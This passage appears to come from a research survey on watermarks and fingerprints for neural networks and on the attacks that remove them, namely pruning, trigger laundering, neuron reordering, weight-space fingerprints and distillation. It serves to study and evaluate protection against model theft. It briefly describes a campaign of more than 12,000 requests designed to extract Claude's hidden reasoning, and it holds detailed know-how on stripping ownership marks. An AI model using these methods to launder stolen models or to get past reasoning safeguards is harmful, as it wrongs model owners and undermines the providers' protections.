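The black-box attack took longer than the original training in six of the seven cases. It also reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by at most 0.3 points on MNIST. In the test with abstract images on CIFAR-10, the new model still gave 20 per cent of the secret answers. Lukas and colleagues later calculated a threshold of about 15 per cent for this kind of mark, so an owner who used it might still have recognised the copy.

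The ratios depend partly on how Shafieinejad and colleagues divided the data. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave half of the training pictures to the owner and half to the attacker. An owner would normally train on all of them, which would take longer and lower the ratios. Splitting the CIFAR-100 data this way reduced accuracy by ten points, so they let the attacker use pictures from the owner's training set. The lowest ratio in the table, 5 per cent, therefore comes from the test in which the attacker had the most suitable data.

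Shafieinejad and colleagues decided when to stop the white-box attack partly by measuring how many of the secret answers the model still gave. A thief without the trigger set could not measure this.

One proposed way around the problem is to train a separate detector that examines a model's internal activity and estimates whether it carries a watermark. The detector was right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Building it required ten watermarked and ten unmarked models, so someone with one stolen model would spend far more on the detector than on training a replacement. Someone who planned to steal many models could reuse it.

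### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. Developers use it to make models smaller and faster. People who use it to remove a watermark hope that the secret answers are stored in parts of the network that ordinary photographs rarely use. Pruning needs only the weights and very little computing, although people often retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage.

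Pruning alone works poorly. *Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) reproduces figures from the researchers who proposed the logo mark. In their test, deleting 90 per cent of a CIFAR-10 model's weights reduced its accuracy from 78 to 65 per cent, but the model still gave more than 99 per cent of the secret answers. With a mark made of unrelated pictures, deleting the same share of weights cut the secret answers to 11 per cent, but accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary accuracy and the secret answers declined together, which made it hard to find an amount of pruning that removed the secret answers without losing accuracy.

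A combined method called fine-pruning does better. The attacker first deletes the neurons that respond least to ordinary pictures, then fine-tunes the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues improved fine-pruning by using their own learning rates, but REFIT still produced more accurate models.

### Reconstructing and unlearning the trigger

The attacker can also try to work out what the trigger looks like and train the model to ignore it. Aiken and colleagues call their three-step version "laundering".

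The first step borrows a technique that other researchers developed to find malicious backdoors. For each class, the attacker searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put almost any photograph in that class. The altered photograph is:

**x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ**

Here x is the original photograph, Δ is the patch, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The patch replaces the photograph where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. The search tries to keep the mask as small as possible while still reliably producing the wrong answer. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably close to a planted trigger.

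In the second step, the attacker runs ordinary and patched photographs through the model and compares how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons that respond much more strongly to the patched photographs probably help produce the secret answers, so the attacker sets their incoming weights to zero. In the third step, the attacker retrains the model on both sets of photographs, with the patched ones labeled correctly.

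The reconstructed patch does not have to look like the real trigger. In one test, the owner's trigger was a readable word. The reconstruction was not recognisable as writing, but it activated enough of the same neurons to remove the watermark.

The method is less suited to abstract or unrelated pictures, because they have no shared patch for the attacker to find and no correct label to restore. Aiken and colleagues gave the reconstructed pictures the label of the class that seemed least likely to carry a mark. They also found that resetting neurons in the early layers of a deep network badly damaged its ordinary performance, so on the model of Adi and colleagues they reset neurons only in the second half of the network.

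Repeating the process does not help much. Aiken and colleagues advise against more than three rounds, because the model keeps losing accuracy after the mark is gone. An attacker who cannot test for the mark might easily continue too long.

### How much data removal needs

Aiken and colleagues removed logo and noise marks from CIFAR-10 models with 0.6 per cent of the training data, a few dozen pictures for each class. After they removed the logo mark, the model produced only 1.4 per cent of the mark's secret answers, and its accuracy fell from 90.2 to 87.7 per cent. Removing the noise mark lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. They used 10.8 per cent of the data to remove the mark of Adi and colleagues, which is based on abstract pictures. One picture for each class was not enough to remove any of the CIFAR-10 marks.

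In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) propose WILD, a method that makes better use of a small dataset. They cover random rectangles of each photograph with noise, so that the model learns to recognise partly hidden objects. The rectangles imitate a trigger such as a logo or patch, so the attacker does not need to know what the real trigger looks like. They also add a penalty when the covered and uncovered versions of a photograph produce different activity in the network's last layers, which teaches the model to ignore the covered part.

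With 20 per cent of the training data, the removal method WILD left less than 20 per cent of the secret answers in place for most marks and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. It was less reliable with 10 per cent of the data. One of its three variants left 97 per cent of a logo mark's secret answers in place, and another left 48 per cent. The third removed the mark but lowered accuracy from 91.3 to 86.2 per cent.

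The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 models marked with abstract images. For WILD, it shows the variant that left the fewest secret answers when the attacker had a tenth of the data.

| Study and method | Training data used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Secret answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, REFIT | 20%, plus unlabelled pictures | 93.6% | 92.4% | Below the threshold of 20% |
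| Chen and colleagues, REFIT | Unlabelled pictures only | 93.6% | 90.5% | Below the threshold of 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, WILD | 20% | 91.7% | 89.1% | 14% |
| Liu and colleagues, WILD | 10% | 91.7% | 87.1% | 15% |
| Aiken and colleagues, laundering, mark added after training | 10.8% | 91.6% | 88.3% | 7% |
| Aiken and colleagues, laundering, mark added during training | 10.8% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 7% |

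The teams used different networks and thresholds, so the table cannot show which method is best. Liu and colleagues did test REFIT against WILD, and found that REFIT left between 22 and 100 per cent of the secret answers when the attacker had a fifth of the data. However, they updated the weights differently from Chen and colleagues, so the two teams' learning rates are hard to compare. The result shows that REFIT depends on careful settings, but it is weak evidence that WILD is better.

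All three teams limited the attacker's data because someone who has the whole labelled training set can train a good model without stealing one. Aiken and colleagues point out that earlier studies often gave the attacker so much data that removal was pointless. For example, an attacker with the 10,000 MNIST test pictures could train a new model on them to above 90 per cent accuracy. The argument is weaker for an attacker who lacks labels or wants a large model.

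Aiken and colleagues also argue that a loss of accuracy does not make removal a failure, because the original model's accuracy matters less than the accuracy the attacker could reach alone. An attacker with a few hundred medical images, for instance, cannot train a good classifier, so a stolen model that has lost seven points of accuracy may still be much better than anything the attacker could build.

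### Eleven watermarks against 29 attacks

Most of these studies tested a few watermarks against one new attack, often with different data and thresholds. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarks against 29 attacks under the same rules. Seven train the model to give secret answers, including one entangled watermark, which ties those answers to the ordinary task. Three hide a message in the model's weights or internal activity. The last, DAWN, leaves the model unchanged and gives wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries, so a copy trained on those answers learns the errors.

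Seven of the attacks alter pictures before the model sees them, 15 change the model's weights, and seven train a new model using the old one. An attack succeeded if the match fell below the threshold and the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy. For attacks on the weights, the attacker had a third of the training pictures and the owner had the other two thirds. For attacks that train a new model, the attacker generally had all the training pictures but not their labels.

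Lukas and colleagues classified the attacks by their running time on ImageNet, as a share of the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch. They called an attack fast if it took less than 25 per cent of the training time, medium if it took between 25 and 75 per cent, and slow if it took longer.

| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training an unmarked model | 1 hour | 100 hours |
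| Adding a watermark | About 9% to 20% of training time | Under 2% of training time |
| Removal by transfer learning | About 40% of training time | 23 hours |
| Fewest pictures needed for retraining | About 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Fewest pictures needed for transfer learning | About 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Accuracy lost to the best attack | Less than 1 point | Up to 3 points |

Retraining in this table means training a new model from random weights on the marked model's outputs. It takes about as long as ordinary training, which puts it in the slow class. Transfer learning also uses the marked model's outputs but starts from a different, already trained model. Lukas and colleagues started from one that Google had published for free. The attack took 23 hours on ImageNet, which puts it just inside the fast class.

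Attacks that change the marked model's weights generally took much less time than those that train a new model. The quickest successful attack depended on the watermark. On CIFAR-10, the mark of Adi and colleagues took negligible time to defeat. The entangled watermark and a mark made of unrelated pictures took the longest on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Lukas and colleagues quote a price of $0.43 an hour for a rented graphics card. At that price, training the ImageNet model cost $43 and transfer learning about $10. They conclude that computing is too cheap to deter an attacker. But removing the watermark from a stolen model saves only $33 compared with training a new one, which is little reason to steal a model of this size. The attacker gains mainly by avoiding the work of labelling up to 1.28 million pictures.

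The attacker still needs many suitable pictures. In another attack, Lukas and colleagues trained new models on pictures from a different collection, using the marked model's outputs as labels. This took longer than ordinary training. Almost all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the new model was not accurate enough to be useful.

No watermark withstood every attack, but no single existing attack removed every watermark on both collections. On ImageNet, the noise mark and another backdoor survived transfer learning. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of its answers, removed all eleven watermarks on both collections. An attacker using this combination does not need to know which watermark the owner chose.

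Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning alone removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere they report that DAWN survived it on that dataset. According to the second passage, the only attack that defeated DAWN on CIFAR-10 ran the model on several altered versions of each image and averaged the outputs.

The survey also reports weaker results for some earlier methods. Shafieinejad and colleagues' regularisation method removed the mark of Adi and colleagues on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it removed the logo mark only on CIFAR-10. Regularisation and the technique of reconstructing and unlearning a trigger both often weakened a watermark without pushing the score below the threshold. In general, watermarks were harder to remove from ImageNet models, so low-compute removal on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence about larger models.

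These results favour the attacker in one respect, because the reported running times leave out the search for good settings that a real attacker would have to do. Lukas and colleagues tried several settings for each watermark and each attack, then assumed that both sides knew the outcome of every combination and chose accordingly.

### Watermarks that return

In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) tested plain fine-tuning against the watermarking scheme of Adi and colleagues and four later ones, using CIFAR-10 and two kinds of network. The owner trained the model on 70 per cent of the data, and someone else then fine-tuned it on the remaining 30 per cent, at one of three learning rates. The result again depended heavily on the learning rate, and all the schemes lost secret answers in at least some tests. ROWBACK, which is designed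 to spread the mark evenly through the network, usually lost the most.

Ngo and colleagues then tried to restore the watermarks by retraining the fine-tuned models on the owner's original photographs, without the trigger set. When the earlier fine-tuning had been gentle, the secret answers often returned, sometimes completely. This seems surprising, because ordinary photographs contain no information about the trigger set.

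They explain the effect by picturing the model's error as a landscape where each position is a different setting of the weights. The original training moved the model into a valley where it answered both the photographs and the trigger set correctly. Gentle fine-tuning pushes the model up the side of this valley, and training on the original photographs then brings it back down. If the fine-tuning is strong enough to push the model into another valley, training on the same photographs no longer restores the secret answers.

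Recovery worked best for watermarks made from unrelated pictures. In one of the two kinds of network, their scores rose again even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, although they fluctuated widely. Logo watermarks often did not return, and retraining sometimes weakened them further. Ngo and colleagues suggest that photographs with a logo share so many features with ordinary photographs that any further training interferes with the watermark.

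A model that fails verification may therefore still contain enough of the watermark for the owner to recover it. To prevent this, an attacker has to change the weights more, which risks losing more accuracy or requires more data to restore it.

The owner would also need permission to retrain the suspect model. Ngo and colleagues suggest this could happen through a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, or through an impartial party that examines it during a dispute. A thief who only answers queries can refuse both. The owner would also have to show that the same retraining does not produce the secret answers in models that never had the watermark.

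The same idea may be more practical for licensed customers, who can accidentally erase a watermark when they adapt a model to their own data. Ngo and colleagues propose mixing some of the owner's original photographs into the customer's fine-tuning data, so the weights stay closer to the original valley. The customer never sees the trigger set, but the owner has to share part of the training data, which may be valuable.

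## Marks and traces read directly from the weights

Removing a backdoor watermark changes some of the model's answers and may damage others, but an attacker may be able to defeat a watermark in the weights without changing the model's behavior.

### A message in a layer's average weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first watermark for neural networks. It hides a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier. Such a layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. The owner reads the message in three steps:

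1. Average the filters, position by position, to get a single list of numbers.
2. Multiply the list by a secret matrix that has one row for each bit.
3. Write 0 for each negative result and 1 for every other result.

Suppose a layer has two filters with three weights each, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.6). Their average is (0.3, −0.2, 0.4). If the rows of the secret matrix are (1, −1, −2) and (1, −2, 1), the calculation is:

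- First bit: 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.3, which gives 0
- Second bit: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1, which gives 1

The message is 01. An unrelated model would match each bit about half the time, so a useful message must be much longer. Uchida and colleagues used 256 bits, in a layer whose average has 576 numbers.

The owner writes the message during training by adding a penalty for wrong bits:

**Total error = ordinary error + λ × message error**

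Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network can do its task about equally well with many different sets of weights, so the penalty only has to steer training towards a set that contains the message. On CIFAR-10, the marked model misclassified 7.97 per cent of pictures and the unmarked model 8.04 per cent.

All 256 bits of the message were still correct after fine-tuning, and after Uchida and colleagues deleted the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights. Deleting 80 per cent caused two errors. Writing a second message over the first did more damage in some layers, with error rates from 0.4 to 30.9 per cent. *RIGA* (2019), which presents a later weight watermark, cites an overwriting attack that easily removed the mark but requires knowledge of the owner's method.

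### Changing the layout of a network

An attacker who doesn't know the method can change the mark by reordering neurons, which have no fixed order. In the example above, each weight in a filter multiplies the output of one neuron in the previous layer. If the attacker swaps the second and third of those neurons, along with the second and third weights in both filters, each filter still adds up the same products, so the model's output is unchanged. But the average is now (0.3, 0.4, −0.2), and the owner reads 10 instead of 01.

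Averaging was meant to keep the watermark readable after someone reorders a layer's filters, but it only works for filters in the marked layer, not for those in the layer before it.

In a similar attack, called rescaling, the attacker doubles the output of the third neuron and halves the third weight in both filters. The model's output is again unchanged, but the average becomes (0.3, −0.2, 0.2) and the message becomes 11. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also lists weight shifting among the attacks that change the numbers an owner reads while preserving the model's behaviour.

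An attacker can also add neurons that have no overall effect. Each filter in the example would then have four weights, but the secret matrix would still have three columns, so the owner could not multiply them. Uchida and colleagues had described this kind of change as a possible severe attack and left it for future work.

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turns these ideas into an automatic attack. Neurons with zero weights are easy to find, so the attack uses two less obvious kinds of dummy neuron. One is a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to zero, such as 2, −0.5 and −1.5. The other replaces a real neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights sum to the original weight. The attack then shuffles and rescales the neurons to hide the additions.

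Yan and colleagues say that a worthwhile attack should not take more resources than training a model from scratch and should not clearly reduce the model's quality. Their own attack takes far fewer resources than training from scratch. It needs no data, no training and no knowledge of the watermark, only random numbers and a few arithmetic operations for each group of neurons. They give no running time, but the removal cost ratio must be close to zero for computing and is zero for data.

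The enlarged model takes more compute to run, because adding 5 per cent more neurons to every layer increases the number of weights between those layers by about 10 per cent. Reordering and rescaling do not add compute.

Yan and colleagues tested an attack that adds neurons to a model against nine schemes that read a watermark from the weights. The models classified, generated or described images, and the attack left all their quality scores unchanged. For all but one scheme, the owner's reading procedure could not run because the added neurons had changed the size of the marked layer. To give the owner a better chance, the team removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size again. Most of the marks still failed verification, even when the attack had added fewer than 5 per cent more neurons.

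### Restoring the layout before reading the mark

An owner can respond by undoing the changes before reading the mark. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposes putting reordered neurons back in their original order. Changes that add or rescale neurons are harder to undo.

Yan and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack by merging neurons whose incoming weights were proportional and deleting those that had no effect. This removed all the dummy neurons, but all nine marks still failed verification, because an owner without the original model could not tell how the attacker had rescaled the weights. An owner who can compare against the original can recover both the order and the scale with some extra computing.

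Jiang and colleagues automated the repair in a system called CANON. It runs test inputs through the suspect model, looks for neurons whose activity rises and falls in proportion, merges or deletes them, and adjusts every later layer that uses their output. The team tested it on four kinds of image network, nine watermarks and attacks that enlarged each layer by 20 per cent or more. It restored every watermark to its original score, usually in less than a minute.

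CANON's success in recovering marks depends on having the original model, although the paper presents recovery without it as one of its contributions. On one network, the attack had reduced the match for Uchida and colleagues' mark to 57 per cent of the bits. CANON raised this to 100 per cent with the original model, but only to 58 per cent without it. Of the nine schemes, only RIGA recovered well without the original, with 90 to 99 per cent of its bits correct.

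Most owners keep their original model, so they can probably undo this kind of attack for very little money. In a dispute, however, they would have to show the original to a judge or an expert. If that person can match the two models neuron by neuron, the match is already strong evidence of copying, and the watermark adds little except a link to the owner's name.

An attacker also has some options left, because Jiang and colleagues experimented only with the handwritten digits of MNIST and with attacks that preserve the model's behaviour exactly. Fine-tuning the enlarged model would change the dummy neurons by different amounts, which could make them harder to group. CANON also does not carry its corrections through attention layers, which are central to language models.

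### Traces left by pretraining

Weights can also carry fingerprints that nobody planted. Pretraining starts from random weights, so two independently trained models end up with different weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights by much less than this difference.

A direct comparison of the weights would fail after reordering or rescaling, just as a watermark does. A useful fingerprint therefore has to rely on quantities that these edits don't change. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) takes its fingerprint from a language model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. One weight matrix, W_Q, turns a token into a "query", and another, W_K, turns it into a "key". The attention between two tokens depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other.

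An attacker can multiply W_Q by a matrix C and cancel the effect by changing W_K. The attacker can also reorder the model's internal numbers, which is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix P. To get around both edits, SELF computes two products:

**A = W_Q W_Kᵀ**

**B = W_Qᵀ W_K**

After the attacker's edits, A becomes P A Pᵀ and B becomes Cᵀ B (Cᵀ)⁻¹, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. The edits change the numbers in both matrices, but the singular values of A and the eigenvalues of B stay the same.

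Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. A matrix that stretches one direction threefold and leaves another unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1, and swapping its rows does not change these values. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales the directions that it does not turn.

SELF collects the 256 largest values of each kind from the first eight layers and adjusts them so that only their relative sizes matter. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. A distance below 24 counts as evidence that one model derives from the other. The table shows distances from Llama2-7B.

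| Model | Relationship to Llama2-7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Trained on 500 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
| Llemma-7B | Trained on 700 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B-pruned | Pruned to 1.3 billion parameters | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | Independent | 34.5 |
| MPT-7B | Independent | 44.6 |

SELF correctly classified 99.6 per cent of cases on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven families. This figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold partly for its accuracy on the same collection, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99 per cent accuracy.

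The mathematical guarantee does not cover every edit that preserves a model's behaviour. Many language models multiply the input to each attention layer by a stored list of scaling factors. Someone could double one of these factors and halve all the weights it feeds, which would change A and B without changing the model's output. An owner could undo this by multiplying the stored factors into the weights before computing the fingerprint.

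SELF also misses models that learned only from another model's outputs. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama2-7B and also learned from the outputs of OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. Its distance from Llama2-7B was 0.4, but its distances from the other two were 56.5 and 44.6, well above the threshold.

### Comparing attention patterns

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by its internal activity. It gives the model pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as statements that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect, and measures how the changed word shifts the model's attention.

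Each attention head in a language model produces a table of how strongly the tokens in a sentence attend to one another. To compare two models, AttnDiff runs 60 pairs of sentences through each. For every pair and every head, it subtracts one sentence's table from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then checks whether the pairs that produce similar changes in one model also do so in the other, and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. The two models can have different numbers of layers and heads, because the comparison is between pairs of sentences. Processing a model with 7 billion parameters takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

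Six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, including CodeLlama and Llemma, scored at least 0.985 against the original, and nine pruned versions scored at least 0.987. Models made by combining the weights of several parents scored at least 0.956 against each parent.

The overall error rates are less impressive. The AttnDiff paper describes a test with 36 related and 33 unrelated models. A threshold of 0.25 caught all the related models, but the reported precision of 82 per cent implies that it also flagged eight unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches but missed eight related models.

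The choice of sentences could also affect the result. The SELF paper shows this for HuRef, another fingerprint that depends on the tester's inputs. By searching for suitable inputs, the researchers raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent. Agreeing on the inputs before examining the suspect model would make such manipulation harder.

### Attempts to erase the trace

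Both teams tried to erase their own model fingerprints. SELF measures the resulting damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It treats a perplexity of 60 or more on a standard text collection as unacceptable, because older and much smaller models score lower.

| Attempt | Effect on the trace | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Train Llama2-7B to move away from its SELF fingerprint | Distance stayed below 17 | Much worse predictions by the ninth step |
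| Train Llama2-7B to imitate Qwen2.5-7B's SELF fingerprint | Distance of about 6 from Llama and 53 from Qwen | Perplexity of up to 4,071 by the fifteenth step |
| Prune Llama2-7B at a ratio of 25% | Distance stayed below 24 | Perplexity above 60 |
| Train a Gemma-2 model for 96 steps to suppress AttnDiff's signal | Similarity of 0.988 to 0.991 on new sentences | 1.3 to 2.7 points less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning |

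In the AttnDiff test, the attacker knew between 12 and 48 of the 60 sentence pairs. When the attacker knew 12, the similarity on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but the similarity on a fresh set barely changed. Owners can therefore protect themselves by keeping some sentences secret. The attacked models predicted the test text less accurately than ordinary fine-tuning would have allowed, but still better than the model did before the attack.

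These attempts used very little computing. Their failure mainly shows that simple, low-compute attacks don't work, and it leaves open whether a successful attack would need nearly as much computing as retraining. AttnDiff says that its test does not establish robustness to unrestricted attacks.

The first SELF attack in the table was also poorly suited to its purpose. It minimised 1 divided by the distance, so the push to move further away weakened quickly as the distance grew, and at a distance of 10 it was a hundredth as strong as at 1. The attempt to imitate Qwen did not have this weakness, but it was short and ruined the model.

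The distance for Llemma is better evidence that ordinary training does not erase the trace. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so training a model of the same size on 700 billion more took about 35 per cent as much computing as the original pretraining. Llemma's distance was still well under SELF's threshold. But its developers wanted a good model for mathematics and had no reason to alter the fingerprint.

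A more targeted attack might be much cheaper. W_Q and W_K make up about 16 per cent of Llama2-7B's weights, and SELF reads them in only 8 of the model's 32 layers. An attacker could replace those weights, about 4 per cent of the total, with random numbers and train the model until it worked well again. Neither team tested this. It would probably cost far less than pretraining the whole model, although the owner could respond by comparing the weights in other layers.

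### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In 2025, a fingerprint of this kind led to a public accusation against Huawei. On 30 June, the company released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub. The analysis reported an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's model and Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025).

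zhangxinyue (2025) gives the correlation as 0.927, for the distribution of the models' attention weights. The analysis also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in the code that Huawei had released. Separately, a former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, as noted in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available.

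Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had developed the model independently and trained it from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, rather than continuing to train another company's model. It also said the team had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai Global reported in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

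The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but Huawei's explanation accounts for it, and code can be reused without the weights. The correlation of 0.927 is more relevant to the weights, but its value as evidence depends on how often independently trained models score as high on the same measure, which can't be determined from that figure alone. Huawei's best evidence would be copies of the weights from early in training, since a model trained from scratch should show no trace of Qwen at the start.

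Outsiders could make this comparison because both companies had published their weights. SELF requires a suspect model's weights and AttnDiff requires its internal activity, so both have the access problem of white-box verification. Yan and colleagues describe a proposal for the owner to first gather evidence by querying the service, then use the legal system to get access to the weights.

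## Copying a model through its answers

Comparing weights can only detect a model that still contains some of the original weights. A model made by extraction, which means training on the original's answers, contains none of them and often lacks the original's backdoor watermark too.

### From questions to a new model

Extraction has three steps:

1. The attacker collects inputs of the kind that the model handles, such as unlabelled photographs.
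2. The attacker sends them to the model, which researchers call the teacher, and saves its answers.
3. The attacker trains a second model, the student, to give the same answers to the same inputs.

The answers can include a probability for each class, not just a label. A blurred photograph might come back as 70 per cent lorry and 25 per cent car, and the student can learn from both numbers. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the teacher. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for such copies, cites a 2019 attack that worked without access to the teacher's design or training data.

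A backdoor watermark often gets lost because the student learns only from inputs the attacker chose, such as 100,000 photographs of cars and dogs. These include none of the owner's abstract pictures and nothing with the owner's secret logo, so the teacher never gives a secret answer for the student to learn. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that the student can still give a few secret answers, and some newer watermarks are designed to survive extraction.

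An attacker who starts the student from random weights saves the work of labelling but little or no computing, judging by the times Shafieinejad and colleagues measured.

### Extracting a traffic-sign classifier

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, ask whether that saving makes extraction worthwhile. They say a good model is valuable because suitable data can be hard to get, labelling is slow, and training takes a lot of computing. In their view, extraction helps only with the labelling.

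The teacher was a watermarked classifier that sorts German traffic signs into 43 types. It was trained on 39,209 pictures, and its accuracy was 96.1 per cent. The student had the same design and training settings.

In the first experiment, the attacker has no pictures of traffic signs and sends other pictures instead. The table shows the student's accuracy under two published attacks, each named after its first author.

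| Pictures sent to the teacher | Papernot, 50,000 pictures | Papernot, 100,000 pictures | Tramèr, 100,000 pictures | Tramèr, 500,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.8% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| YouTube Faces | 73.2% | 78.7% | 74.6% | Not tested (78.0% with 376,000) |
| Random images | 7.6% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The best result for the Papernot attack used 100,000 pictures, or 255 per cent of the original training set, and the student was still 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. The pictures were general photographs from ImageNet, so the 255 per cent applies to an attack with the wrong kind of picture and doesn't show how many unlabelled photographs of traffic signs an attacker would need.

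Li and colleagues also write that the Tramèr attack could match the teacher with about 1,275 per cent of the original data. Their appendix contradicts this, giving an accuracy of only 94.1 per cent for that amount.

In the second experiment, the attacker has 5,000 of the original training pictures and generates more with the Papernot attack, which alters existing pictures in whatever direction most changes the student's answers. The teacher then labels the new pictures, and the attacker trains the student again. Reaching about 95 per cent accuracy took 9.5 ± 1.9 times as long as training from scratch on labelled pictures.

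It is unclear how much of that time the student's own training took. The paper says that extraction "saves some training time" and gives a figure of 12.8 per cent, which could be the share saved or the share used. Either way, generating the pictures took about nine tenths of the total or more.

A third test, in the appendix, may matter more for the cost comparison. Li and colleagues trained a student on about 5,000 of the original pictures (12.8 per cent), with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The student reached 95.4 per cent, and a model trained on the same pictures with their ordinary labels reached 95.0 per cent. They argue that distillation looked economical in earlier studies because those studies compared it with training on larger sets than necessary.

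This result also makes the figure of 9.5 look less general. An attacker with 5,000 real pictures of traffic signs could apparently have used the teacher to label them and trained on them without generating any more. This would take about as much computing as training on 5,000 pictures that people had labelled, so the attacker would save only the work of labelling.

Extraction seems to take less computation when the attacker starts with more suitable images and a trained model. The transfer-learning attack by Lukas and colleagues took less than a quarter of the training time on ImageNet, but their attacker had all the training images and a free model to start from. In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, the attacker had few suitable images and started from random weights.

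### What a language model's answers replace

Unlike this attacker, people who copy language models usually have both questions to ask and a model to start from. Questions are easy to write or collect, and several companies publish capable models that anyone can train further.

The teacher's answers save money mostly in post-training, because pretraining text needs no labels. To improve a model at programming, a developer can pay experts to write solutions to difficult problems, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model may fail many times for each success. A stronger teacher model can instead write a worked solution for the price of a query, and the student can learn from it through ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts.

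The full cost includes the queries, the further training, and the base model that the copier starts from. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tests a watermark for language models, describes a small distillation experiment in enough detail to estimate each part. The researchers gave the teacher model the openings of 40,000 web texts and had it write 512 more tokens for each. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, with three passes through the results.

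| Part | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 20 million tokens of answers | At most $100, at half a cent per thousand tokens |
| Further training | 67 million tokens, counting all three passes | About $5 |
| Base model | About 15 trillion tokens of pretraining | About $1 million, which Meta paid |

The estimates for training use the same formula and prices as the earlier example with 7 billion parameters.

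The $105 cost of distillation isn't directly comparable with the $1 million cost of training, because most of the student's ability came from the base model. The student was also worse than its teacher. Its perplexity was 18.5 or 21.0 per cent higher and its accuracy 2.4 or 3.1 per cent lower, depending on which of two teachers the researchers used.

It is fairer to compare the cost of copying with what the same copier would spend to improve the same base model without the teacher. The nine days of post-training for Olmo 3 32B cost roughly $440,000. A copier with a similar base model would pay $25,000 for a billion tokens of answers at $25 per million, plus about $800 in computing to train on them three times. If those answers could fully replace the original post-training, copying would cost about 6 per cent as much.

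Whether a billion tokens would be enough depends on the skill and the quality of the answers. But the example suggests that buying the answers is likely to cost far more than training on them, since a million tokens costs $25 to buy and, for a student of this size, about 27 cents to train on once.

A copier may also have to pay for failed attempts. Companies that sell access to their models often hide the full reasoning behind an answer, because it is valuable training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude models to reveal their reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

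### The allegations of 2026

In 2026, several American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. Just Security writes that Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Anthropic gave the most detailed counts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company extended its accusations to seven developers and gave new counts for five of them.

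| Developer | February count | September count | Period of the September count |
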